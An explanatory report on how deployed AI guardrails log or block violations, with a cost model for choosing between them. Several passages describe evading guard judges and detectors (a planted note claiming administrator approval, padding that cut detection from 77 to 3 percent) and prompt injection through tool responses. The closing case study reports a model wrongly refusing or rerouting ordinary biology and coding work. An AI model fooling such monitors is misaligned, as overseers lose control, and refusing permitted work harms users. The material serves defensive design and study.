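# Logging versus blocking in deployed AI guardrails

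## What a guardrail does when it detects a violation

A guardrail is an automatic check on an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. Because it sits outside the model, the organisation that puts the system into use (the deployer) can add one to a chatbot that another company built, and can change it later without retraining the chatbot. Guardrails typically check for hateful, sexual or violent text, encouragement of self-harm, personal data such as card numbers, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules. Some AI systems are agents, which run commands, send messages or edit files as well as answering questions, and their guardrails have to cover those actions too.

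A deployer can set a guardrail to log violations or to block them. In logging mode, the guardrail records a violation and lets it through. In blocking mode, it stops the violation before it takes effect. The same detector can be used in both modes, but the consequences fall on different people. Because every detector makes mistakes, blocking turns away some people with legitimate requests, while logging lets real violations continue unless somebody reads the log and acts on it.

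### From prompt to verdict to action

Cloudflare, a company that runs network infrastructure for websites, sells a gateway that sits between a deployer's application and the AI model it uses. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao follows one prompt through it. A user types "Teach me how to steal company data without being detected". The gateway first sends the prompt to Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier model that labels text as allowed or as a violation. Llama Guard labels the prompt unsafe in the category "non-violent crimes". The gateway then checks whether the deployer chose to ignore, flag or block prompts in that category. This deployer chose block, so the user gets a short error message and the prompt never reaches the application's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. If the deployer had chosen flag, the classifier would have returned the same label,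 but the prompt would have gone on to GPT-4o mini.

If a prompt passes, the model writes an answer, and the gateway checks the answer before the user sees it. Amazon describes the same sequence for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Bedrock tests the prompt against all the deployer's policies in parallel to save time. If any policy triggers a block, Bedrock returns a message that the deployer wrote in advance and discards whatever the model was producing.

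An agent needs checks in two more places. Microsoft lists four for Foundry, the service on its Azure cloud where customers build and run AI models and agents:

- the user's input
- the tool call, meaning the action an agent proposes and the data it would send
- the tool response, meaning whatever comes back
- the final output

If an office agent proposes to email a spreadsheet to an outside address, the tool-call check runs on that request before the email program receives it. Tool responses are also checked because a web page or document the agent fetches can contain instructions that a third party planted for the agent.

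Microsoft estimates that each check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so an agent that makes ten tool calls with all four points switched on goes through 22 checks and takes roughly one to two seconds longer. Deployers can leave points out, and sometimes do so by accident. In Foundry, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in the user's input and the final output, so nothing scans the tool calls or tool responses for violence, whatever the model's settings were.

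The verdict is usually a grade, and the deployer picks the grade at which the guardrail acts. Guardrails differ in what their grades measure. Azure's filters estimate how bad the text is, on a scale of safe, low, medium and high. In Microsoft's examples, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is safe under violence, and a message in which someone struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide asks for advice is low under self-harm. Azure blocks from medium upwards by default, so it lets the second message through. The strictest setting described in Microsoft's *Configure content filters* would block it.

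Bedrock's content filters estimate the classifier's confidence in each detection. AWS explains in *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that the deployer sets a filter strength, and at "high" the filter acts even on low-confidence detections. Raising the strength therefore makes Bedrock stop content on weaker evidence, which is different from setting Azure to stop milder text.

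### False alarms and misses

A false positive is a legitimate request or action that the guardrail flags. A false negative is a violation that it misses. The base rate is the share of all requests and actions that are violations, and precision is the share of flagged requests and actions that are violations.

In an invented example, a company assistant receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 20 are real violations, a base rate of 0.2 percent. The guardrail flags 100 requests, and 15 of those are real violations. It catches 75 percent of the violations and wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of the legitimate requests, but its precision is only 15 percent. Logging the 85 false positives gives someone more entries to review, whereas blocking them stops 85 legitimate requests from the company's own staff. The five violations the guardrail misses go through in either mode.

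The cause of a false positive can be hard to trace. Rota (2026), a customer writing on Microsoft's support forum, reported that Azure's filter was blocking safe requests. The reply listed ambiguous wording and sensitive phrases hidden in the customer's own source documents as common causes. When the source documents are the cause, the user who gets the error may have typed nothing unusual.

### Actions short of a block

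Logging and blocking are the two ends of a range of responses. A guardrail can also warn the user and continue, or ask a person to approve the agent's action before it happens. It can redact part of the text. Bedrock's "mask" action, which AWS offers only for personal data, replaces a name or an email address with a tag such as {NAME} and lets the rest of the text through. A guardrail can also fall back, sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

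The product determines which of these responses a deployer can use. Model Armor, Google's guardrail service, can remove sensitive data from a text, but when a customer connects it directly to Google's Gemini models, the cleaned text is not passed on. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that a match in blocking mode stops the whole request instead.

Some guardrails return a verdict and leave the deployer to act on it. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for each kind of risk and takes no action. The deployer's code has to decide what each score means, for example that 0.9 means block and 0.6 means human review. It can request a score at any point, including just before a tool runs. Google Cloud classes its Model Armor as a detector when an application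 calls it directly, and the application has to act on the verdict. Model Armor can enforce its verdicts itself when used through the built-in connection to Google's model platform. A guardrail that only returns verdicts, even correct ones, won't stop a request unless someone writes the code to act on them.

### The same choice in three cloud services

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer the choice between logging and blocking as a product setting. In addition to the Bedrock filters, AWS has a control for the tool calls of agents that customers run on its AgentCore service. Customers can write rules about which actions an agent may take, and each rule has its own mode.

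| Product | Logging setting | Blocking setting | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (prompts and answers) | Detect (action "NONE") | Block, or mask for personal data | Covers only calls that refer to a guardrail, or that an administrator has brought under one |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (tool calls) | LOG_ONLY | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Google Model Armor, connected to Gemini | Inspect only | Inspect and block | Inspect only |
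| Microsoft Azure (hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm) | Annotate only | Annotate and block | Blocks at medium severity and above |

Azure's guardrail blocks violations by default, but running the command that connects Google's Model Armor to Gemini sets up a guardrail that blocks nothing. Google Cloud says customers must also enable its logging service, Cloud Logging, before they can view the results. If they run only the connection command, the guardrail doesn't stop violations and customers can't see which violations it detected.

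Bedrock's detect mode returns its finding in a trace, a block of technical detail attached to the response. A typical trace shows that the filter detected violence with low confidence and took no action. Azure's annotations are labels in the response, with one field for whether the filter detected something and another for whether it blocked it. The deployer's software must store the trace or annotations for anyone to consult them later.

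AWS presents detect mode mainly as a way to try out a guardrail before it affects customers, and it describes AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode in similar terms. LOG_ONLY is more elaborate, because a customer can apply it to a single new rule while existing rules stay in force. AgentCore then tests each tool call against all the rules, enforces only the active ones, and reports separately what the new rule would have done. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a switch that puts the whole set of rules into LOG_ONLY at once. Microsoft has no equivalent for agents so far. In Foundry, where agent guardrails are still in preview, Microsoft offers "annotate" only for models, and a control on an agent must both annotate and block.

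The three companies also differ on who may change the setting. Any Azure customer may move the severity threshold up or down, but turning off the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, or setting them to annotate only, needs Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft states that it is not currently possible to become one. New customers therefore cannot put these filters fully into logging mode. They can, however, set the filters to block only high-severity text, and Microsoft notes that annotations can still be returned for the levels no longer blocked. Text of low and medium severity can then pass with a label, as it would in logging mode. Any customer may set the jailbreak filter to annotate only or turn it off.

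Within the customer's organisation, only someone with the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher can create or edit an Azure guardrail. A programmer without that role can still name a different guardrail in a request, which overrides the one attached to the model for that request.

Google leaves the decision to the customer, and people fairly far down in the customer's organisation can make it. An administrator can set minimum settings, which Google calls floor settings, for a whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, the lowest level takes precedence when these conflict, and a project can be set to disable whatever it would have inherited. This requires a special administrator role, so an ordinary developer cannot do it, but a central security team's company-wide rule still may not apply in every project.

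AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes guardrails that administrators can impose on one account or on every account in an organisation. If several guardrails apply to the same call, all of them run and the most restrictive control takes effect. Administrators attach a numbered version, which the accounts under them cannot edit. The organisation-wide form became generally available in April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). Callers can tag parts of a prompt so that the guardrail reads only those parts, unless an administrator sets the tags to "ignore". AWS recommends this setting in its instructions, but the accompanying sample configuration uses "honor".

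### Checking before or after the text appears

Chat products usually stream answers, showing the text as the model generates it, so the first words are ready to show before there is a complete answer to check. A synchronous check holds back each piece of text until the guardrail clears it, while an asynchronous check lets the text appear immediately and examines it afterward.

AWS and Microsoft both check synchronously by default, so the user sees the answer arrive in chunks after a short delay. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the asynchronous mode adds no delay, but the user may see inappropriate content before the guardrail detects it and blocks the rest of the answer. Masking does not work in this mode because by the time the guardrail finds something like a phone number, the user has already received it.

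A synchronous check can also leave part of a blocked answer on the user's screen, because it clears a streamed answer piece by piece. Redpanda, a data company that sells its own gateway, says the gateway holds each batch of text until the guardrail allows it. If a later batch fails, the stream ends, but the user keeps the earlier batches. So if an answer is harmful only when its two halves are read together, the user may already have the first half when the guardrail blocks the second.

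According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the stop signal in asynchronous filtering arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 150 to 200 English words. In one of its sample exchanges, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the words start to appear immediately. When the filter for copyrighted text stops the stream, the stretch of text it has just checked is nearly 1,000 characters long, and all of it has already been delivered. Microsoft's service does not retract that text, so it stays on the screen unless the deployer's programmers have built the application to remove it.

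An asynchronous block falls between logging and blocking. For text the user has already seen, it does about as much as a log entry, since the deployer learns of the violation only shortly afterwards. It does block the rest of the answer. How much protection this gives depends on where the harm lies. Most of an abusive story several pages long would never appear, but a password or a short set of dangerous instructions fits easily within 1,000 characters. In its contract terms, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over a model's output, but it warns that text the filter flags only after display might not qualify.

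Withdrawal also works only for text shown on a screen. A guardrail can't withdraw an email that an agent has already sent, so it can block a tool call only if it finishes its check before the tool runs. Otherwise it is only logging violations, even if it is set to block them.

When Microsoft (2023) announced the asynchronous filter, customers had to apply, and only approved, trusted customers with certain kinds of use could have it. It is now open to all customers. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing, and recommends the default filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. A new Azure customer can choose to show up to 1,000 characters of high-severity violent text before the filter blocks it, even though the customer cannot choose to log that text and let it through.

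### When the guardrail itself breaks

A guardrail can crash, run slowly or lose its connection. The deployer, or more often the vendor, has to decide in advance what happens to traffic when it does. A guardrail that fails open lets traffic through unchecked, while one that fails closed stops all traffic. This choice is separate from the choice between logging and blocking, so a guardrail in blocking mode can still fail open.

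Google Cloud lists three conditions under which its platform skips its guardrail, Model Armor, and continues with the request: Model Armor is not available in the region, the platform temporarily cannot reach it, or it has an internal error. Google Cloud acknowledges that these cases "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". They can occur even when Model Armor is set to inspect and block. Blocking mode still reports configuration errors, such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota, and a request fails if it names a settings template that is missing from its region. Quotas are easy to get wrong because each exchange uses two checks. In Google Cloud's example, 500 users a minute need at least 1,000 checks a minute, and the customer should request 1,200 or 1,300 to leave a safety margin. Even when there is no outage, the connection to Gemini does not screen prompts that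 contain uploaded documents such as PDFs, so a deployer who wants those checked has to send them to Model Armor separately.

Azure fails open as well. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code and an error message that reads "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this message. An application that does not will treat the response like any other.

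During such an outage the deployer has less than logging mode. The request goes through, and there is no verdict to record.

Other vendors have decided differently. Redpanda's gateway fails closed, meaning that it rejects a request if it cannot complete a check. LiteLLM, a gateway to models from many companies, can call Google's Model Armor, and by default it fails the request when Model Armor returns an error. Under the default settings, the same error therefore has opposite effects depending on whether a deployer reaches Model Armor through LiteLLM or through Google's own platform.

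The case for failing open is that the guardrail's downtime otherwise becomes the product's downtime. According to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*, if an administrator mistypes the identifier of an organisation-wide guardrail, every Bedrock call fails across the part of the organisation it covers. AWS advises customers to start with a few accounts partly for this reason. For a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, a few unscreened replies probably matter less than an afternoon with no chatbot. But for an agent that can make payments, it seems hard to justify letting unchecked actions through because a server was slow.

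A deployer can find out how often a guardrail fails open, but not from the model's answers alone. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, points out in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a normal answer with no block signal does not prove that any screening took place. It advises customers to turn on Cloud Logging and count skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones.

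## Weighing missed violations against wrongful blocks

A simple model can compare the expected harm from blocking legitimate requests with the expected harm from letting violations through. Deployers usually have to guess some of the inputs, so the model is mainly useful for finding out which inputs the decision depends on.

### The cost rule

The model looks at a single flagged event and uses four quantities:

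- p, the guardrail's precision
- H, the harm a violation does if it goes through
- C, the cost of a wrongful block, such as a lost sale or an employee's wasted half hour
- r, the share of the harm that later review of the log still averts

If the guardrail blocks the event, the deployer loses C when the event was legitimate, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of blocking is therefore (1 − p)C. If the guardrail logs the event, harm follows only when the event was a real violation, and review averts part of it. The expected cost of logging is p(1 − r)H. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than p(1 − r)H, which rearranges to:

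p > C / (C + (1 − r)H)

The right-hand side is the threshold that precision has to exceed to justify blocking. If a missed violation does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block and nobody reads the log, the threshold is 1 percent. At a precision of 2 percent, the deployer should block, even though 98 of every 100 events the guardrail stops are legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this threshold and gives a similar example, in which a bank can rationally decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

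So far the model assumes that a block removes the harm. But an employee whose request the company chatbot refuses may paste the same document into a private account, and an agent may reach the same result with a different command. Let d be the share of the harm that reappears after a block in a place nobody monitors. Blocking a real violation then costs dH instead of nothing, and the condition becomes:

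p > C / (C + (1 − r − d)H)

Review and displacement equally weaken the case for blocking. Suppose review would avert 60 percent of the harm and 40 percent would reappear elsewhere after a block. Then r + d is 1, the threshold is 100 percent, and blocking is never better than logging, however precise the guardrail is. The block prevents no more harm than review would have, and it turns away legitimate users when a flag is wrong. If r + d is above 1, blocking does worse than logging even when every flag is right.

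The idea of only logging some detected violations is older than AI guardrails. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues applied it to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. They compared the damage an attack could do with the cost of responding to it, and proposed only logging the attack when the response would cost more. Their test for whether to respond left out precision, although they included the disruption of legitimate activity in the cost of false alarms.

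*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a rule of the same form for agents, but replaces d with a broader term, the difference between the expected future losses after a block and after letting the action through. It also proves that this term cannot be determined from logs alone. Two agents can behave identically while nothing blocks them, and the same detector can make the same errors on both, yet after a block one can stop while the other proposes a new violation.

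Ray then reran an agent with and without guardrails on tasks that contained planted attacks. In 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. For a laxer guardrail, the counts were 29 and 22, a difference that chance could explain. The stricter guardrail reduced successful attacks, but in a larger set of runs it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent.

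### A worked example

One developer found that the classifier for its own coding agent missed 17 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of legitimate actions. If an agent took one million actions and 100 of them were violations, a classifier with those error rates would raise 83 true flags and about 4,000 false ones, so about 2 percent of its flags would be correct.

Suppose a violation costs $1,000, a wrongful block costs $5, and d is zero. If nobody reviews the log, r is 0 and the threshold is 5/1,005, or 0.5 percent. Precision is above that, so the deployer should block. The wrongful blocks would cost $20,000, whereas logging would allow $83,000 of harm. If review averts 95 percent of the harm, the threshold rises to 5/55, or 9.1 percent. Precision is now below the threshold, so the deployer should log. Logging would allow $4,150 of harm, while blocking would still cost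 $20,000.

With these figures, logging becomes better than blocking when r + d reaches about 76 percent. If a deployer's reviewers avert half the harm and the deployer expects 30 percent of it to reappear elsewhere after a block, r + d is 80 percent, so logging is slightly better.

The assumed base rate matters as much as the quality of the review:

| Violations per million actions | Precision | No review (threshold 0.5%) | Review averts 95% (threshold 9.1%) |
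|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | Log | Log |
| 100 | 2% | Block | Log |
| 1,000 | 17% | Block | Block |

The model leaves out the cost of review, which makes logging look cheaper than it is. In the middle row, logging with good review saves $15,850 compared with blocking, across 4,083 flags, so blocking is cheaper if checking a flag costs more than about $3.90. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour would have to average less than four minutes per flag for logging to stay cheaper.

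The model also treats r as fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard that sends risky actions to a human reviewer, whose reliability falls as the guard sends more. Reliability probably falls as logs grow, too. Someone who has to find 83 real violations among 4,083 entries, soon enough to limit the damage, is unlikely to avert 95 percent of the harm. Low precision on its own favours logging, but it also makes the log longer, which makes it hard to keep r high.

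### Rare violations and false alarms

The classifier in the example wrongly flags only 0.4 percent of legitimate actions, but its precision is 2 percent. Legitimate actions outnumber violations by about 10,000 to one, so it wrongly flags about 40 legitimate actions for every violation that occurs. People tend to overlook this ratio when they judge a test by its accuracy, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

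Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the standard account for computer security. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both but wrongly flags one event in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2 percent of its alarms are real. For two in three alarms to be real, it can wrongly flag only one event in 100,000. Catching more intrusions raises that share only slightly. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that catches 70 percent of intrusions would still have 58 percent of its alarms be real.

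Axelsson was mainly worried about the person reading the alarms. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its alerts are false. A guardrail that blocks automatically avoids alarm fatigue, but its false alarms then block users' legitimate requests. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still did not clearly understand how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

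Tests of AI guardrails tend to understate the share of alerts that will be false, because their test sets contain far more attacks than a deployer is likely to see. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors that search an agent's record of actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then trained their own detectors, one of which caught 77 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 19 percent of other sessions. If 2 percent of sessions contained an attack, 7.6 percent of that detector's alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

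That precision also depended on which legitimate sessions were included. It was 11.7 percent when they were all ordinary and 3.9 percent when they were all designed to look suspicious. A deployer whose staff do security research or medical work should expect precision closer to the lower figure than a vendor's test would suggest.

*StepShield* (2026) compares two detectors of misbehaving agents on a test set in which 8.1 percent of the runs are bad, which it calls a realistic base rate. A language model acting as judge catches 95 percent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5.6 percent of the others, so 60 percent of its flags are right. A detector that matches fixed patterns catches 86 percent of the bad runs but wrongly flags 78 percent of the others, so only 9 percent of its flags are right, barely better than picking runs at random. If only one run in 10,000 were bad, about 0.2 percent of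 the language model's flags would be right.

The same correction can reverse a recommendation about how strict a guardrail should be. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tested a gateway that gives each agent request a risk score and denies requests above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 75 to 60 stopped 92 more attacks and denied 77 more legitimate requests. They concluded that the stricter setting is right for anyone who thinks stopping one attack is worth denying more than about 0.84 legitimate requests. But their test set held 1,093 attacks and only 555 legitimate requests. In traffic with 100 attacks per million actions, the same change would stop about 8 more attacks and deny about 139,000 more legitimate actions, or roughly 16,500 wrongful denials per attack stopped. If a violation costs $1,000 and a wrongful block costs $5, a deployer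 should accept at most 200 wrongful denials per attack stopped.

A deployer can also calculate the base rate of attacks above which a stricter setting is worthwhile. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard assigns each tool call a concern level. Blocking from level 2 upwards, instead of only at level 4, cut successful attacks from 19.6 to 3.2 percent but raised wrongful blocks of harmless tasks from 3.6 to 14.6 percent. With the costs from the worked example and no review, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if more than about one task in 300 contains an attack.

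Classifier scores, which are all that one AWS service returns, need the same adjustment before they can be read as probabilities of a violation. Elkan gives the formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of violations and legitimate requests, the formula multiplies the odds from the score by the odds of a violation in real traffic. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so if one request in 10,000 is a violation, the corrected probability is about 0.09 percent. That is too low to justify a block even at the 0.5 percent threshold. The correction assumes that violations and legitimate requests each look the same in real traffic as they did in training.

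### Several checks in a row

Deployers often run several checks on the same request, and in blocking mode any one of them can stop it. Suppose each of five checks wrongly blocks 10 percent of the legitimate requests that reach it, independently of the others. Of 100 legitimate requests, 90 pass the first check, 81 pass the second, and about 59 pass all five. Together, the checks wrongly block about 41 percent of legitimate requests (1 − 0.9⁵).

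A false-alarm rate of ten percent is within the range of real products, at least on benchmarks. *Safety-Flag* (2026) puts the false-alarm rates of four dedicated guard models at 3.8 percent for ShieldGemma, 4.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, 13.1 percent for WildGuard and 18.7 percent for Aegis. ShieldGemma had the lowest rate but missed half the violations. Benchmarks probably contain more borderline text than everyday traffic, so live rates may be lower.

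An agent's task goes through many more checks than a single chatbot request. By Microsoft's count, an agent that makes ten tool calls triggers 22 checks. If each check wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of legitimate items, about 8 percent of legitimate tasks would run into at least one wrongful block. Keeping that share under 1 percent would require each check to wrongly block no more than about one legitimate item in 2,200.

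Real checks are rarely independent, because similar classifiers tend to make mistakes on similar wording. Ray gives the limits for a guardrail that blocks when any of its checks flags a violation. With five checks that each have a 10 percent rate of wrongful blocks, the combined rate is 10 percent if they all make the same mistakes and 50 percent if their mistakes never overlap. Overlap also limits how many more violations the extra checks catch. If each misses 17 percent of violations and they all miss the same ones, the five together still miss 17 percent.

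A deployer should judge a new check by the flags that no existing check raises. A check can have respectable overall precision because it catches the same obvious violations as the others, even if nearly everything it alone flags is legitimate. The deployer can detect this by running the new check in logging mode first, though five checks in logging mode can together flag 41 percent of legitimate traffic and make the real violations hard to find in the log.

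### A separate decision for each kind of violation

All the quantities in the rule vary with the kind of violation, so a deployer who averages them can get the wrong answer. Suppose a guardrail raises 1,000 flags in a week, 100 for leaked passwords and 900 for rude language. Sixty of the password flags are real, and each real leak costs $2,000. Ninety of the rude-language flags are real, and each costs $2. A wrongful block costs $5, and nobody reviews the log. Across all the flags, precision is 15 percent and the average violation costs about $800, so the rule favours blocking everything. But the rule should be applied to each kind separately. The password flags have a precision of 60 percent, far above their threshold of 0.25 percent, while the rude-language flags have a precision of 10 percent, well below their threshold of 71 percent. Blocking the rude-language flags would cost $4,050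 in wrongful blocks to prevent $180 of harm.

Lee and colleagues used relative points to score the damage from network attacks and the response to them. An attacker gaining full control of a machine scored 100 for damage and 40 to 60 for the response. Scanning a network for weak spots scored 2 for damage and 5 to 7 for the response. Because the response score is higher than the damage score, their rule calls for only logging a scan.

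The size of a possible loss can matter as much as its kind. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above 23 percent, and a $5,000 payment when it is above about 2.3 percent. A deployer could set a payment agent's guardrail in the same way, logging small suspicious transfers and blocking large ones.

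Precision varies as widely. In the tests by Ali and colleagues, a simple rule limiting each request to its own customer's data stopped all 91 attempts to cross that line and denied no legitimate request. Such a rule belongs in blocking mode however one weighs missed violations against wrongful blocks, unless blocked attempts simply move elsewhere. But 58 percent of the attacks that planted false information in an agent's memory still succeeded with every layer of defence switched on. The requests were synthetic and the team wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the contrast between the two kinds of attack is more informative than the percentages.

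Improving a guard's check sometimes helps more than switching between blocking and logging. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read a record, plan a change and find that somebody has altered the record in the meantime. For example, an agent might be about to publish a batch of data that had passed validation. Publishing is unsafe if the validation has since failed, but safe if a colleague has only added an audit note. A guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked all of the harmless cases, and a guard that compared version numbers blocked 80 percent. A third guard rechecked the facts that made the action safe, and it blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe write they were designed to stop. However, someone had to list the relevant facts for the third guard in advance, and it let through all five hazards that were missing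 from the list.

### Where the rule breaks down

The harm H is usually the hardest number to estimate. Lee and colleagues warned that attempts to put every cost into dollars usually mislead, and advised comparing relative sizes instead. A deployer can avoid some of the guesswork by solving for the H at which the two modes cost the same. In the worked example, that is about $240 without review and about $4,800 with review that averts 95 percent of the harm. Judging whether a typical violation costs more than $240 is easier than estimating its exact cost. If plausible estimates fall both above and below the threshold, the deployer can't use the rule to choose between the modes. A deployer that counts only its own losses will log too much, because it bears most of the cost of wrongful blocks while a missed violation can harm someone else, such as a patient whose medical record is leaked.

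Rare disasters are a more serious problem because H is an average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 violations cost $10 and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,010, and with C at $5 and no review, the threshold is 0.5 percent. But a deployer who examines 100 past violations has a 90 percent chance of seeing only the $10 ones. That deployer would estimate H at $10 and the threshold at 33 percent, and would probably choose to log. Review can look better than it is for the same reason. Reviewers who correct all 999 small violations but miss the large one have handled 99.9 percent of the cases while averting about 1 percent of the harm.

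Even a correct average counts one loss that would bankrupt the company the same as many small losses with the same total. For such harms, a deployer may prefer to set a limit on the share of violations it will miss and accept however many wrongful blocks that requires. Ray tried this with 23 AI judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attacks. When the limit was 5 percent, the calibration procedure set every judge to block everything. At 10 percent, one of the judges Ray examined most closely still blocked 78 percent of the legitimate instructions. The small number of attacks makes the procedure conservative, but deployers with few recorded violations face the same problem.

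Finally, the rule treats precision as fixed, but attackers can change it. Ray added a short note claiming an administrator's approval to the text the judges read. The miss rate rose significantly for 8 of the 11 judges tested, by 20 to 60 percentage points. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each attack, the share their detector caught fell from 77 to 3 percent. They did not test whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent. If the attacks still worked, the detector's precision at a 2 percent attack rate would drop from 7.6 to about 0.3 percent. A deployer who followed the rule mechanically would respond to the lower precision by switching to logging, although by then the detector would miss nearly all the attacks in either mode.

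## What wrongful blocks cost

To apply the cost rule, a deployer has to know how often its guardrail blocks legitimate work and how much harm each wrongful block does. Researchers have measured the frequency in many settings. They have mostly measured the harm in unfinished test tasks, and hardly ever in money or lost customers.

### Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Small classifier models screened every request. When one of them flagged a request, Anthropic's apps sent it to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user about the switch. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch, but that average covers every subject, and a biologist could expect one on nearly every question.

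Anthropic deliberately accepted a high number of false positives when it released Fable 5, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. Tests had shown that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Harmful requests are also hard to tell from legitimate ones. People who develop live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore pose as an ordinary researcher. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

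Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifiers block even though Anthropic knows the requests are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier then gets only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

### When a high false-positive rate can be right

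The cost rule can justify this. Suppose a wrongful fallback costs a user $5 and one successful misuse would do $1 billion of damage. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than one flag in 200 million is a misuse that would otherwise succeed. Reviewing the log afterwards would avert little of the harm, because the attacker would already have the instructions.

The figures are invented, and the argument also holds only if the attacker has no good alternative. If another model gives the same help, most of the harm happens anyway and the block achieves little. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on its finding that the capabilities were unavailable anywhere else.

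How much the broad block harmed biology users also depends on the alternative. If Anthropic had delayed the release, they would have kept using Opus 4.8, which the fallback gave them anyway, and everyone else would have gone without Fable 5. Compared with a delay, the block did biologists little harm beyond interruptions. A precise classifier would have served them much better, but Anthropic had not built one yet.

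The case for blocking is weaker for one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

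Yet every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, so blocking it in Fable 5 prevented little harm directly. Anthropic argues that blocking it still helps because a wide margin keeps attackers further from the dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic also trained the classifier while working with the government on the dispute, so getting the model back on sale may have mattered more to it than preventing the harm the classifier blocks.

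### What users and testers ran into

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers soon after launch, when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute some questions. A separate safeguard restricted help with building advanced language models, and at first users could not see it. Anthropic apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might meet more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

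*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke, with one observer quipping that the model still refused to explain how babies are made. Users also reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. Programmers who called Fable 5 from their own software got only a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

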